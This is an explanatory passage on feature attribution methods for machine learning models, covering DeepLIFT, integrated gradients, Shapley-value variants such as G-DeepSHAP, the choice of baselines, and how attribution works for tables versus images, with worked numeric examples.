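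The correction reliably improves estimates of single features' Shapley values, but it can make estimates of interactions worse. Its random error can grow with the number of features, and grows faster for larger interactions. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features. Without the correction, ProxySHAP can handle more than 1,000 features. In tests on 54 data sets, it was generally more accurate than ProxySPEX and an extension of Kernel SHAP to interactions. Many of the table models in those tests were made of trees, which gives a tree-based imitation an advantage, but Thies and colleagues report that ProxySHAP also did better on neural networks for images, language and graphs.

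## DeepLIFT: passing differences back through a network

The estimators described so far run the model many times and use only its outputs. DeepLIFT also uses the values inside a neural network, and it computes attributions for all the inputs in a single backward pass. For a large image, sampling needs millions of runs, while DeepLIFT needs only one on the image and one on the baseline before the backward pass.

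### Two problems with gradients

Software for training networks already computes gradients, so multiplying each input by its gradient gives attributions with little extra computation. Shrikumar and colleagues designed DeepLIFT to avoid two faults in methods like this.

One is *saturation*. Suppose a network computes 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂), where ReLU is a common unit that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The output rises from 0 to 1 as the inputs' sum rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. When both inputs are 1, a small change to either doesn't change the output, so both gradients are 0 and neither input gets credit. Setting just one input to 0 doesn't change the output either, so replacing inputs one at a time fails as it did for the lender's young applicant.

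The other fault appears at thresholds. If the network computes ReLU(x − 10), the gradient is 0 when x is just below 10 and 1 when x is just above it. Multiplying the gradient by the input makes the attribution jump from 0 to about 10, although the output is still close to 0.

### Multipliers and the chain rule

DeepLIFT compares the input with a baseline. The analyst runs the network on both and records the value of every neuron each time. The difference for a neuron t is Δt, its value for the input minus its value for the baseline. DeepLIFT divides Δt among the neurons or inputs that feed into t, so that their contributions satisfy

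C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ = Δt

Shrikumar and colleagues call this property *summation-to-delta*. It is the efficiency axiom for a fixed baseline.

To carry contributions back through several layers, DeepLIFT uses *multipliers*. The multiplier from x to t is x's contribution divided by its difference, C/Δx. It resembles a gradient, but it covers the whole distance from the baseline instead of a tiny step. Multipliers also have a chain rule:

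m(x → z) = Σⱼ m(x → yⱼ) × m(yⱼ → z)

The sum runs over the neurons yⱼ that lie between x and z. With this formula, DeepLIFT needs rules only for single steps. Two rules cover most networks:

- *Linear rule*: if a neuron adds up weighted inputs, each input's multiplier is its weight. Any constant in the sum cancels out, because it is the same for the baseline.
- *Rescale rule*: if a step has a single input x and output y, as a ReLU does, the multiplier is Δy/Δx. When Δx is close to 0, the gradient replaces this ratio.

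In the saturated network with a baseline of (0, 0), the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so its multiplier is ½. The weights from each input to the ReLU and from the ReLU to the output are all −1, so the full multiplier is (−1) × ½ × (−1) = ½, and each input gets ½. In the threshold example with a baseline of 0, an x of 10.1 gets 0.1, which equals the output.

Shrikumar and colleagues recommend explaining the score that a classifier computes before converting it into a probability. In 2016, they gave the example of a probability that depends on x₁ + x₂, with both baselines at 0. If x₁ is 100 and x₂ is 0, the probability rises from 0.5 to almost 1, and x₁ is credited with 0.5. If both are 100, each is credited with only 0.25, although x₁ hasn't changed. In the score before conversion, x₁ contributes 100 in both cases. When there are several classes, they also subtract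 each input's average contribution across all classes from its contribution to each one, because raising every class's score equally leaves the probabilities unchanged.

### Inputs that cancel

Suppose a lender pays out whichever is smaller, the amount an applicant requests, i₁, or the amount her income supports, i₂. A network can compute this minimum as i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂). If she requests $5,000 but her income supports only $3,000, she gets $3,000. In thousands of dollars, the input is (5, 3), the output is 3, and the baseline is (0, 0).

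The ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 2, so the Rescale multiplier is 1. The request contributes 5 to the ReLU and income contributes −3. The network subtracts the ReLU's output from i₁, so the attributions are 5 − 5 = 0 for the request and 0 − (−3) = 3 for income.

Shrikumar and colleagues consider this misleading because both inputs matter to a minimum. Income lowers the ReLU's output only because the request has raised it. Their *RevealCancel rule* takes this into account by adding up the positive contributions to the ReLU's input, Δx⁺, and the negative ones, Δx⁻, separately. It then averages the effect of each total over the two possible orders. If f is the ReLU and x⁰ its input at the baseline, the positive part's effect is

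Δy⁺ = ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰)] + ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁻ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁻)]

and Δy⁻ has the same formula with the signs exchanged. In the loan example, the +5 raises the ReLU's output from 0 to 5 if it comes first, and from 0 to 2 if it comes after the −3. Its average effect is 3.5. The −3 has no effect if it comes first and lowers the output from 5 to 2 if it comes second, so its average effect is −1.5. The request therefore gets 5 − 3.5 = 1.5, and income gets 0 + 1.5 = 1.5. These are the exact Shapley values.

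Integrated gradients, the closest alternative to DeepLIFT, averages the gradient at points on a straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies each feature's average gradient by that feature's difference from its baseline value. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) found that 20 to 300 points are enough for a close estimate.

For the loan, integrated gradients also gives (0, 3), because income is the smaller amount at every point along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring either answer for a minimum seems "somewhat subjective". An applicant who wants to know which limit decided her payment would probably find (0, 3) more useful.

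### Why RevealCancel is not always exact

Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022) show in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* that RevealCancel treats all the positive contributions to a neuron as one player and all the negative ones as another, and finds the exact Shapley values for those two players. It then divides each player's share among its members in proportion to their contributions. In the loan example each player has only one member, so that member gets the whole share.

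RevealCancel does not always match the Shapley values. Take ReLU(i₁ + i₂ − 2) at (2, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0). The output is 1, and it would be 0 without either input, so the Shapley values are ½ each. Both contributions are positive, so RevealCancel treats the inputs as one player and divides the 1 between them in the ratio 2 to 1, giving ⅔ and ⅓. The Rescale rule gives the same answer here because it always groups all the inputs together. Joining layers with the chain rule is a further approximation, even when the shares within each layer are exact.

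RevealCancel can also give credit to noise. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 until its input exceeds 3, and it receives contributions of +5 and −4 from a baseline of 0. The total is 1, so the output stays at 0. The Rescale rule gives both contributions 0, while RevealCancel gives them +1 and −1. Rescale's zeros are better if a small total means only that the neuron's pattern is absent.

### Digits and simulated DNA

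Shrikumar and colleagues tested the rules on a network that recognised handwritten digits with 99.2 per cent accuracy. They tried to turn one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3, by erasing pixels. For each pixel, they subtracted its attribution for the target digit from its attribution for the original digit. They erased up to 157 pixels, a fifth of the image, starting with those that had the largest positive differences, and measured how far the network's score moved towards the target.

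On 1,000 images, DeepLIFT with RevealCancel did better than integrated gradients and the other back-propagation methods tested. Integrated gradients did about as well as multiplying inputs by gradients, which suggests that saturation and thresholds cause little trouble with these digits. DeepLIFT's advantage therefore probably came from RevealCancel. Using Rescale on various layers made the results worse.

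The DNA test used random sequences of 200 letters, with up to three copies of each of two *motifs* inserted. Motifs are short patterns that proteins bind to, in this case GATA1 and TAL1. A quarter of the sequences contained both motifs, a quarter only GATA1's, a quarter only TAL1's and a quarter neither. The network learned three yes-or-no tasks: whether both motifs were present, whether GATA1's was, and whether TAL1's was. A good method should credit both motifs in the first task but ignore TAL1's in the second.

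Multiplying inputs by gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule sometimes missed the TAL1 motif in the task that needed both TAL1 and GATA1. RevealCancel found both motifs. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals, also found both, but it wrongly credited TAL1 in the task about GATA1. Thresholds mattered more here than with digits. In two of the gradient methods, credit jumped once a stretch of DNA matched a motif moderately well, so a weak chance match could get too much credit.

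The cleanest DNA results came from using Rescale on the convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, and RevealCancel on the final layer, which combines them. With digits, by contrast, Rescale made the results worse on some layers. Shrikumar and colleagues could tell which combination worked because they had planted the motifs, but researchers who use DeepLIFT to discover unknown motifs can't check their results this way.

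Lundberg and Lee repeated the digit test with the same network, turning 8s into 3s in 20 random images. They compared the original DeepLIFT, the version with RevealCancel, LIME and Kernel SHAP, running the last two with 50,000 samples. They concluded that methods closer to the Shapley values did better. The test is small, and the comparison is imperfect because the two DeepLIFT versions explained the scores before the final layer, while LIME and Kernel SHAP explained the model's output.

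### Deep SHAP

Lundberg and Lee also combined DeepLIFT with the Shapley value in a method called *Deep SHAP*. It computes Shapley values for simple parts of the network, converts them into multipliers and combines these using DeepLIFT's chain rule. This helps where a network takes a maximum. Shrikumar and colleagues' 2016 rule for maxima assigns everything to the largest input, so in the quiz game A would get all $5. Deep SHAP can instead use the exact Shapley values, which are $3, $2 and $0.

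As first described, Deep SHAP used the average input as its baseline. Chen and colleagues show that this is generally wrong for nonlinear models. Suppose a model computes ReLU(x − 10), the background data contain the values 0 and 20, and the input is 12, for which the model outputs 2. The average baseline is 10, where the output is 0, so x gets an attribution of +2. But the model's outputs for the two background values are 0 and 10, which average 5, so the correct attribution under marginal removal is 2 − 5 = −3.

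Their generalised version, *G-DeepSHAP*, gets −3 by comparing the input with each background value separately and averaging the results:

φ(x) = (1/|D|) × Σ φ(x, b)

Here D is the background data, and φ(x, b) is the attribution for x with b as the baseline. Chen and colleagues prove that exact Shapley values under marginal removal are averages of this kind. G-DeepSHAP is still approximate because it uses the Rescale rule to compute each attribution in a neural network. In their tests, 1,000 baselines gave consistent results.

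Averaging over real inputs also means that, if the baselines are photographs, the network never has to process an image assembled from unrelated pixels. This is because DeepLIFT runs the network on the input and on each baseline separately. Marginal removal requires the network's outputs for such mixed images, and G-DeepSHAP doesn't run them, so its answer is only approximate.

### Chains of models

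G-DeepSHAP can also explain a chain of models in which one model's output is another's input. Suppose a bank's model uses a credit score bought from another company. An applicant's score is 50 points below the baseline applicant's, and the bank's model gives the score an attribution of −0.20. The credit company finds that her missed payments account for 30 of the 50 points. Missed payments therefore get an attribution of 30/50 × −0.20 = −0.12 in the bank's decision. The two companies must use the same baselines, but neither has to show the other its model.

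Chen and colleagues simulated this arrangement with data on home-equity loans. A tree-based fraud model and a neural-network credit model supplied scores to a bank's tree-based model. Explaining the bank's model alone showed that both scores mattered. G-DeepSHAP produced reasons an applicant could check. It showed that the fraud score depended heavily on how long ago the applicant first opened an account, and the credit score on how recently the applicant had fallen behind on payments.

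They then removed the five of each applicant's 22 features that each method ranked as most important. Removing G-DeepSHAP's top five changed the prediction about as much as removing those of the best methods, Kernel SHAP and the sampling method of Štrumbelj and Kononenko, and G-DeepSHAP was several orders of magnitude faster. In another test, a network turned images of digits into features for a tree model that recognised zeros. G-DeepSHAP did better than Kernel SHAP and LIME and about as well as Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method, and it ran at least ten times faster than any of them.

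These results support G-DeepSHAP as a fast approximation, but Chen and colleagues suggest using it mainly for debugging and for finding scientific leads to investigate further. They say that exact methods or simpler models, when feasible, may be more appropriate for high-stakes decisions.

### One function, two attributions

Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can give different attributions for two networks that always give the same output. They call the property it lacks *implementation invariance*. Their example uses these two networks, which agree for every possible input. At (3, 1), both output 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), the Rescale rule gives:

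| Network | Attribution for x₁ | Attribution for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)) | 2 | −1 |

The networks subtract the 1 at different points, which changes the multipliers. Integrated gradients and exact Shapley values both give the two inputs 1.5 and −0.5 in either network, because neither method depends on how the network is built. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that training could produce either version of a function, depending on the network's random starting values.

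RevealCancel gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both of these networks, but in other cases it can give different attributions for networks that compute the same function. For ReLU(i₁ + i₂ − 2) at (2, 1), its attributions were ⅔ and ⅓. If a network first computes 3i₁ and −2i₁ in separate neurons and then adds them, the function stays the same. But RevealCancel treats 3i₁ as a positive contribution and −2i₁ as a negative one, so its attributions become about 0.57 and 0.43.

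How much this matters depends on the use. A lender shouldn't give an applicant different reasons because of random differences in training, but a biologist looking for motifs can repeat the analysis with several networks and pursue only the patterns that recur.

DeepLIFT and integrated gradients often agree. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, tested both on classifiers for digits, photographs and film reviews. They set random groups of features to zero and checked how closely the sum of each group's attributions matched the change in output. DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule was usually a good approximation of integrated gradients, and it was faster. However, their agreement doesn't show that either method is right. On Inception V3, a large network for photographs, all the gradient-based methods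 tested, including DeepLIFT, poorly predicted whether removing pixels would raise or lower the score.

### Multiplication

Ancona and colleagues found one clear exception, a network for film reviews built from LSTM units. These units contain *gates*, which multiply one signal by another to control how much of the first passes through. The Linear and Rescale rules don't cover this multiplication. If the software uses ordinary gradients for that step, the attributions may not add up to the difference in output.

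Ancona and colleagues illustrate the problem with ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂). At (3, 2), both factors are 2 and the output is 4. With a baseline of (0, 0), combining the Rescale rule with the gradient of the product gives each input an attribution of 4, for a total of 8.

Shrikumar and colleagues had in fact published a rule for products in 2016. If y = u × v, it sets the multiplier for u to

m(u → y) = v⁰ + ½Δv

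where v⁰ is the value of v at the baseline. The multiplier for v has the same form. Each input in the example then gets 2, and the total is correct. For a product of two factors, this rule gives the exact Shapley values. The 2017 paper doesn't include it, and lists recurrent networks, the family to which LSTMs belong, as an open question.

*Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) instead treats the gates as fixed weights, so all the credit goes to the signal that passes through and none to the inputs that opened the gate. Attention, the mechanism at the centre of most current language models, also multiplies values that depend on the input, and *Whatcha lookin' at?* (2019) notes that this makes DeepLIFT harder to apply to BERT.

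### Choosing a baseline

An input that equals its baseline value has a difference of 0, so its attribution is 0 however the network uses it. With an all-black baseline, this is harmless for the blank background of a digit image, but the black pixels of a cat in a photograph also get an attribution of 0, even if the network relies on them to recognize the cat.

Chen and colleagues measured this bias with a network that classified small colour photographs. With an all-black baseline, dark pixels got little credit even when they were clearly part of the object. They got much more when the results were averaged over 1,000 random training images used as baselines. Comparing with random images is also easier to defend, although it explains how a photograph differs from other photographs, not from the absence of an object.

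In a table, the choice of baseline can make the question more precise. Chen and colleagues explained a network's estimate of the risk that a 74-year-old man would die within 15 years. His age and sex had large attributions when the baseline was the general population, but when it was other older men, sex no longer mattered, age mattered less, and physical activity mattered more. They suggest grouping people by characteristics they can't change, such as age and sex, and comparing each person with the nearest group.

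General software leaves the choice of baseline to the user. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (Koenen and Wright, 2023) describes an R package that offers DeepLIFT for tables, signals and images. One of its examples detects skin cancer from a photograph and a row of data about the patient. Such a network needs a baseline for both, and a sensible value for each column doesn't determine what should replace the photograph.

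### Why DNA suits DeepLIFT

Researchers have applied DeepLIFT to unstructured data mainly in genomics. A motif can occur almost anywhere in a DNA sequence, but every position holds one of the same four letters, A, C, G or T, so researchers can describe a typical position without choosing a particular letter.

A network usually receives each position in a DNA sequence as four numbers, with 1 for the letter present and 0 for the others. Shrikumar and colleagues used the letters' background frequencies as the baseline: 0.3 for A, 0.2 for C, 0.2 for G and 0.3 for T. Suppose a motif detector gives A a weight of 2 at one position and the other letters a weight of 0. If the letter there is A, its difference from the baseline is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and the position contributes 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 to the detector.

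An all-zeros baseline would be less reliable. Adding 1 to all four weights and subtracting 1 from the detector's constant would leave the detector's value unchanged for every real sequence, but with a baseline of zeros, the position's contribution would rise from 2 to 3. With the letter frequencies as the baseline, it stays at 1.4, because the baseline's four numbers add up to 1, as a real letter's do. In 2016, Shrikumar and colleagues used zeros and avoided the problem by first subtracting the average of the four weights from each weight.

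The frequencies still don't describe a real sequence, since no position is three-tenths A. The alternative is to shuffle the letters of the sequence being explained. A shuffled copy has the same letters, and the network can process it like any other DNA, but most of the motifs are gone. One shuffle may create a new motif by chance, so Shrikumar and colleagues averaged the attributions over several shuffles. The comparison then shows how the order of the letters affects the output, given how many there are of each.

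The results are also easy to read because researchers draw each letter at a height that matches its attribution. A motif then appears as a run of tall letters that they can compare with known binding patterns. But when a sequence contains several copies of a motif, the copies share the credit, as the two debt columns did, so each looks less important than a single copy would.

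## Why tables fit, and where they do not

Every position in a DNA sequence holds one of the same four letters, which gives DeepLIFT a reasonable neutral input to compare against. In a credit or hospital table, each column also has its own heading, units and range of past values, which stay the same from row to row. Shapley values and QII directly use all three.

### What a table provides

In *Explaining ML predictions with SHAP*, Basu (2025) took 45,211 records from a Portuguese bank's telephone campaigns and trained a tree-based model to predict which customers would open a term deposit. The model used 15 columns, including the customer's job, account balance, housing loan and response to an earlier campaign. A bank employee can understand an attribution for any of these without asking whoever built the model, and can object if it looks wrong. Doctors can do the same. According to *Explainable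 Artificial Intelligence in Assisted Reproductive Technology*, SHAP rankings for fertility treatment usually feature familiar predictors such as the woman's age and the number of embryos, so an unfamiliar one stands out.

Fifteen attributions also fit on one chart. *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data*, a review of health studies, found charts showing between 6 and 50 columns, most often 20. Having few columns also keeps computation manageable. Fifteen columns have 32,768 coalitions, and TreeSHAP computes exact marginal attributions for a tree-based model without evaluating every coalition separately.

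The table also supplies replacement values. For example, in the column for how the bank contacted each customer, another row might supply "telephone" in place of "cellular".

A column means the same thing in every row, so its attributions can be combined across rows to describe the whole model. A plain average may not work. In a linear model under marginal removal, a column's attributions average exactly zero over the background data, because rows above the column's mean cancel those below it. Basu instead averaged the absolute values of the attributions, and the contact column had the highest average. A plot of that column's attributions against its entries then showed that "cellular" raised the prediction more than "telephone" did.

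Pixel attributions can't be usefully averaged across images. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations. At one company, which detected facial expressions in videos of drivers, engineers could study the heat maps for a single video but had no useful way to average them over 100 million frames.

### Which methods people use on which data

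Another company in those interviews used Shapley values to explain its credit-risk models, most of which worked on tables. But for a language model that flagged malicious reviews, it used integrated gradients to show moderators which words mattered. Shapley values were the most common kind of feature attribution in the study.

Newer reviews describe a similar division. *Recent Applications of Explainable AI (XAI)* (2024) covers 512 papers published between 2021 and early 2024, which often used SHAP or LIME for tables and gradient methods such as Grad-CAM for images. Grad-CAM uses gradients inside an image network to draw a coarse heat map of the regions that affected the output. *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that studies mainly used SHAP and LIME for structured data, Grad-CAM for images, and attention weights for text and genetic sequences. In the lifestyle review,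 21 of the 22 studies that explained their models used SHAP.

The type of data in a study's title can be misleading, however. Fotopoulos (2026), in *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, reviewed 371 studies and found large differences between types of scan:

| Type of scan | Studies | Used SHAP | Used Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 139 | 50 | 29 |
| MRI | 104 | 22 | 30 |
| Mammography | 46 | 3 | 19 |

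Although SHAP seems to be a common method for images here, at least for CT, methods of its kind often assigned importance to clinical data or to *radiomic features*, which are measurements, such as a tumour's shape and texture, that software calculates from the scan. In those studies, the researchers had turned the image into a row of a table before explaining anything.

These counts show where people use the methods, not where the methods work best. Availability affects the counts, since TreeSHAP comes in a standard package for tree-based models and Grad-CAM is readily available for image networks. Reviewers' choices of which studies to include also affect them. *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* found SHAP to be the most common method but included only studies that used quantitative data, so it can't show a preference for tables over images. A good fit also doesn't guarantee popularity.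 QII suits tables better than DeepLIFT does, yet *Explainable AI in healthcare*, a review of 36 studies, lists DeepLIFT among the notable methods and doesn't list QII.

More importantly, over 58 per cent of the 512 papers contained no evaluation of their explanations. In *Artificial intelligence, explainable deep learning, and generative models for osteoporosis*, a review of bone-disease models, SHAP was the leading method for tables, but none of the studies measured whether the explanations were faithful to the model. Without such checks, SHAP's frequent use on tables does not show that it is more accurate on them.

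There is also much less evidence for text and audio than for tables and images. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) counted 35 papers that used tables, 27 that used images, 4 that used text and 1 that used audio, across all explanation methods.

A fairer comparison would test the same method on several kinds of data with known answers. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) does this with simple images, time series and tables. The tasks differ too much for the scores to be used to rank the data types. On the time series, Kernel SHAP did badly, but versions of SHAP that explained windows or regions of the series came much closer to the known answers. This suggests that choosing meaningful units matters more than having a table.

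### Reasons an institution can give

Attributions by column are useful to lenders because they can cite a column such as "existing debt" in a refusal letter, whereas "pixel 7" would explain nothing. Among the organisations that Bhatt and colleagues studied, one wanted to give customers reasons for its underwriting decisions and another needed explanations to answer complaints. Financial firms also had to audit their models internally, and their data scientists saw explanations as a way to check whether a model was sound.

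European law creates a similar demand. Articles 13 to 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation give people subject to automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 classifies systems for cancer diagnosis as high-risk, and Fotopoulos notes that such systems will have to be transparent enough for hospitals and other deployers to interpret the output. Neither law requires Shapley values, and an attribution doesn't automatically satisfy either.

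The main users were engineers checking their own models. The credit-risk company gave its explanations to risk analysts and loan officers, and hoped to show them to customers eventually. It expressed the attributions as percentages, as in "55% of the decision was decided by your age".

Percentages are easy to read, but they omit the baseline and the direction of each attribution. For the refused applicant, the sizes of the five attributions add up to 0.42, so debt's 0.18 would be reported as 43 per cent of the decision. She wouldn't learn that this figure depends on comparing her with the average applicant. If the bank compared her debt with zero instead and left the other attributions unchanged, debt's share would rise to 54 per cent. She also wouldn't learn from the percentage alone that her income and age had worked in her favour.

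### Correlated columns and split categories

A list of reasons also depends on how the bank arranges its columns. Suppose it replaces the debt column with three that nearly always agree: the debt on the application form, the debt reported by a credit agency and the debt at the end of last month. A linear model that gives each a third of the original weight makes almost the same predictions, but under marginal removal the applicant's −0.18 for debt becomes three attributions of about −0.06. Missed payments, at −0.15, now come first, so a letter that gave only the main reason would no longer mention debt.

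One data scientist told Bhatt and colleagues that this was a practical difficulty and asked how to assign importance when features are correlated. Conditional removal doesn't solve the problem, because it also splits credit between correlated columns. It works better to treat the three debt columns as a single feature, adding and removing them together, though someone still has to decide which columns to group.

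Categories cause a related problem. Many models accept only numbers, so analysts often replace a category with several columns of zeros and ones. Suppose 50 per cent of applicants own their home, 30 per cent rent and 20 per cent live with family. A linear model subtracts 0.10 from the score of anyone who rents and 0.05 from the score of anyone who lives with family. A second version instead adds 0.10 for owning and 0.05 for living with family, and starts from a constant that is 0.10 lower. The two versions give every real applicant the same score, but for a renter marginal removal gives:

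| Column | Her value | Attribution, first version | Attribution, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns home | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Rents | 1 | −0.07 | 0 |
| Lives with family | 0 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| Total | | −0.06 | −0.06 |

In the first version, renting counts against her. In the second, renting gets an attribution of zero, and the main reason is that she doesn't own a home. The explanations differ because the two versions give different outputs for rows that can't occur, such as someone who both owns and rents. If the analyst treats housing as one feature, it gets −0.06 in both.

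Adding up the separate attributions works here because the model is linear. When the columns interact with other columns, the sum can differ from the attribution for the whole category, just as debt's total credit fell from 3 to 2 when the table listed it twice. Basu avoided the problem by using a tree-based model that accepts a category in a single column.

### Columns nobody can read

Some column headings mean nothing to the reader. Basu's second example used smartphone data to recognise activities such as walking and sitting. The data has more than 500 numeric columns, with names like "fBodyAcc-bandsEnergy()-1,8". Although the data is structured, a large attribution for such a column would tell a phone's owner very little. Radiomic texture measurements can be just as obscure to a patient.

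Developers can sometimes avoid this by designing columns that people can understand. The company that studied drivers trained separate networks to detect signs of drowsiness in video, such as closed eyes and yawns, and then fitted a simple model to a table of their outputs. An attribution for the simple model can identify yawning as the reason for a drowsiness warning. It can't show whether the yawn detector was right or which part of the video the detector responded to, so the detector's output still needs its own, harder explanation.

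### Rows that cannot exist

A table provides valid replacement values for each column, but those values may not be valid together. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, measured the effect of this on several public data sets. One data set contained seven measurements of abalone, a kind of sea snail, including sizes and weights. The measurements had an average correlation of 0.89, since a snail with a long shell is usually heavy too. Marginal removal ignores this correlation and can give the model a large snail's length with a tiny snail's weight.

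For each coalition, Olsen and Christensen compared the estimated value with the model's prediction for the complete row, and averaged the squared differences. The right conditional values make this score as small as possible:

| Data | Columns | Average correlation | Marginal removal | Best conditional estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 7 | 0.89 | 8.679 | 1.135 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.35 | 0.196 | 0.125 |
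| Wine | 11 | 0.20 | 0.145 | 0.071 |

The scores are in different units for each data set, so they can only be compared within a row. The score was more than seven times as high under marginal removal for abalone, and about one and a half to two times as high for the other data sets. This doesn't prove the marginal attributions were wrong, because the score uses conditional removal as the target.

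### Causes and advice

Familiar column headings can make attributions seem to explain more than they do. In Basu's bank model, customers whom the bank had contacted more often during the current campaign got lower predictions. The calls may have annoyed customers, or the bank may have stopped calling people once they agreed, so that those with the most calls included many who kept refusing. The model would learn the same pattern and produce similar attributions in either case, so a manager can't tell from the attributions whether calling less often would increase sales.

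Basu left out one column, the length of the call, because the bank can't know it before phoning. Call length was closely related to the outcome, so an attribution might have ranked it highly, although it would have been useless for deciding whom to call. To recognize that including such a column is a mistake, someone has to know when each column gets its value, which an attribution doesn't show.

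The same risk has more serious consequences with hospital tables. One predictor in the fertility review is "progesterone on the trigger day". That sounds like something a doctor could adjust, but the attribution is not evidence that adjusting it would help the patient.

### Tabular foundation models

Conditional removal avoids impossible rows but has usually been slow. TabPFN, a neural network pre-trained on more than 100 million artificial tables, makes it faster. A user gives TabPFN a table of examples with known answers, plus some new rows, and it predicts the answers for the new rows without further training.

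Olsen and Christensen used TabPFN to estimate the value of each coalition. To estimate the value of the coalition containing the refused applicant's income and age, for example, an analyst would give TabPFN the incomes and ages of past applicants and the bank model's score for each. TabPFN would then predict the model's score from her income and age. This prediction estimates the average score among similar applicants, so the bank's model never has to score a mixed row. The method can explain any model, because TabPFN learns only from that model's outputs.

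On a version of the abalone data with eight columns, this took about 4 minutes, compared with nearly 12 hours for the best earlier method, and was slightly more accurate. On a census table with 14 columns, Olsen and Christensen report that it took three days instead of 35. Part of the gain came from hardware, because TabPFN ran on a graphics processor and the earlier methods ran on ordinary processors. The calculation still covered every coalition, and the census table has 16,384 of them.

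TabPFN did less well when the model being explained was made of trees, whose output changes in steps. On the wine data, its best score was 0.129, compared with 0.071 for random forests trained separately for each coalition (lower is better). That limits its usefulness, since many models for tables are made of trees.

TabPFN also accepts missing entries, so leaving a column blank seems a simpler way to remove a feature. But a model that accepts a blank may not treat it as an unknown value in the sense that the Shapley calculation needs. Olsen and Christensen gave TabPFN the complete past data and blanked the removed columns only in the row being explained. On the seven abalone measurements, one version's score worsened from 1.14 to 5.96. They suspect that TabPFN's training included few tables with entire columns missing. It did much better when they included examples with the same columns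 blank.

Other researchers want foundation models to produce the attributions themselves. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) builds Shapley value estimation into such a model, so that users get explanations without a separate calculation. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) estimates feature importance without access to the model being explained. This could help an outsider who can't run a bank's model. But like Sliwinski and colleagues' measure, which doesn't run the model either, it can't distinguish two models that make the same decision about every past applicant.

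## Images, audio and video: many samples and no ready-made parts

Images, audio and video lack a table's ready-made columns. A reader learns little from an attribution for one pixel or one sound sample, and averaging attributions by position doesn't help, because objects appear in different places in different examples. Neighbouring values also carry nearly the same information. If an analyst replaces one pixel on a dog's nose, the pixels around it still show the nose, so the model's output barely changes.

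Grouping pixels or samples into larger parts eases all these problems and greatly reduces the computation. But somebody has to choose the groups, and the choice affects the attributions.

### Dividing an image

Analysts mostly use square patches or superpixels. Square patches are easy to produce, but a single patch may contain half an ear and some sky. Superpixels follow the edges in the picture, so they fit objects better, but they vary in size, and their boundaries change with the software's settings.

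The way a picture is divided into features can change the attributions a lot. For example, a model might output 1 for "bird" if a picture shows the head and at least some of the body, and 0 otherwise. If the head is one feature and the body is another, each gets 0.5. Suppose a finer grid divides the body into nine patches, any one of which is enough. Adding the head then changes the output from 0 to 1 unless the head comes before all nine patches, which happens in one order in ten. The head therefore gets 0.9, and the whole body gets 0.1. If the model instead outputs 1 only if the picture shows the head and all nine patches, each of the ten features gets 0.1, so the body's total is 0.9.

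| What the model needs | Head, with the body as one feature | Head, with the body as nine patches | Whole body, as nine patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| The head and any part of the body | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| The head and the whole body | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The body's share falls in the first row for the same reason that an applicant's debt received less total credit when it was listed twice. A bank can delete the duplicate column, but nearly every patch of a photograph partly duplicates its neighbours.

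Drawing the result as a heat map also requires choosing how to spread each group's attribution over its pixels. For measurements over time, *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) requires the values of a segment's points to add up to the segment's attribution, which means dividing the attribution by the segment's length instead of copying it to every point. Suppose a segment of 4,000 points has an attribution of 0.4 and one of 1,000 points has 0.3. Copying makes the longer segment look more important, but dividing gives its points 0.0001 each and the shorter segment's points 0.0003, so the shorter one stands out. In the same way, a large patch of sky can look faint on a heat map even though its total attribution is high.

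The best remedy is to use parts that a person would name. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (Pollard and Wray, 2025) describes PixelSHAP, a method from the same year that treats all the pixels belonging to one concept as a single feature. An analyst can then average the attributions for "dog" across many photographs, wherever the dog appears in them. But other software has to find the dog first, and its mistakes carry over into the explanation. Such parts also can't represent something that belongs to no object, like the sepia tint in Ribeiro and colleagues' example.

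### What to put in the gap

Once the analyst has chosen the parts, removing one usually means painting over it. Consider a very simple model that scores pictures for "black cat" by their darkness. The score is 1 minus the average brightness, where black is 0 and white is 1. A black cat fills two of a picture's four equal patches and a white wall fills the other two, so the score is 0.5. The Shapley values depend on the fill:

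| Fill | Score of a picture made only of the fill | Each cat patch | Each wall patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Mid-grey | 0.5 | +0.125 | −0.125 |
| White | 0 | +0.25 | 0 |

With a black fill, the cat gets no credit even though it raises the score. A real network responds to shapes as well as darkness, but a completely black patch would still get 0, as it did from DeepLIFT with a black baseline.

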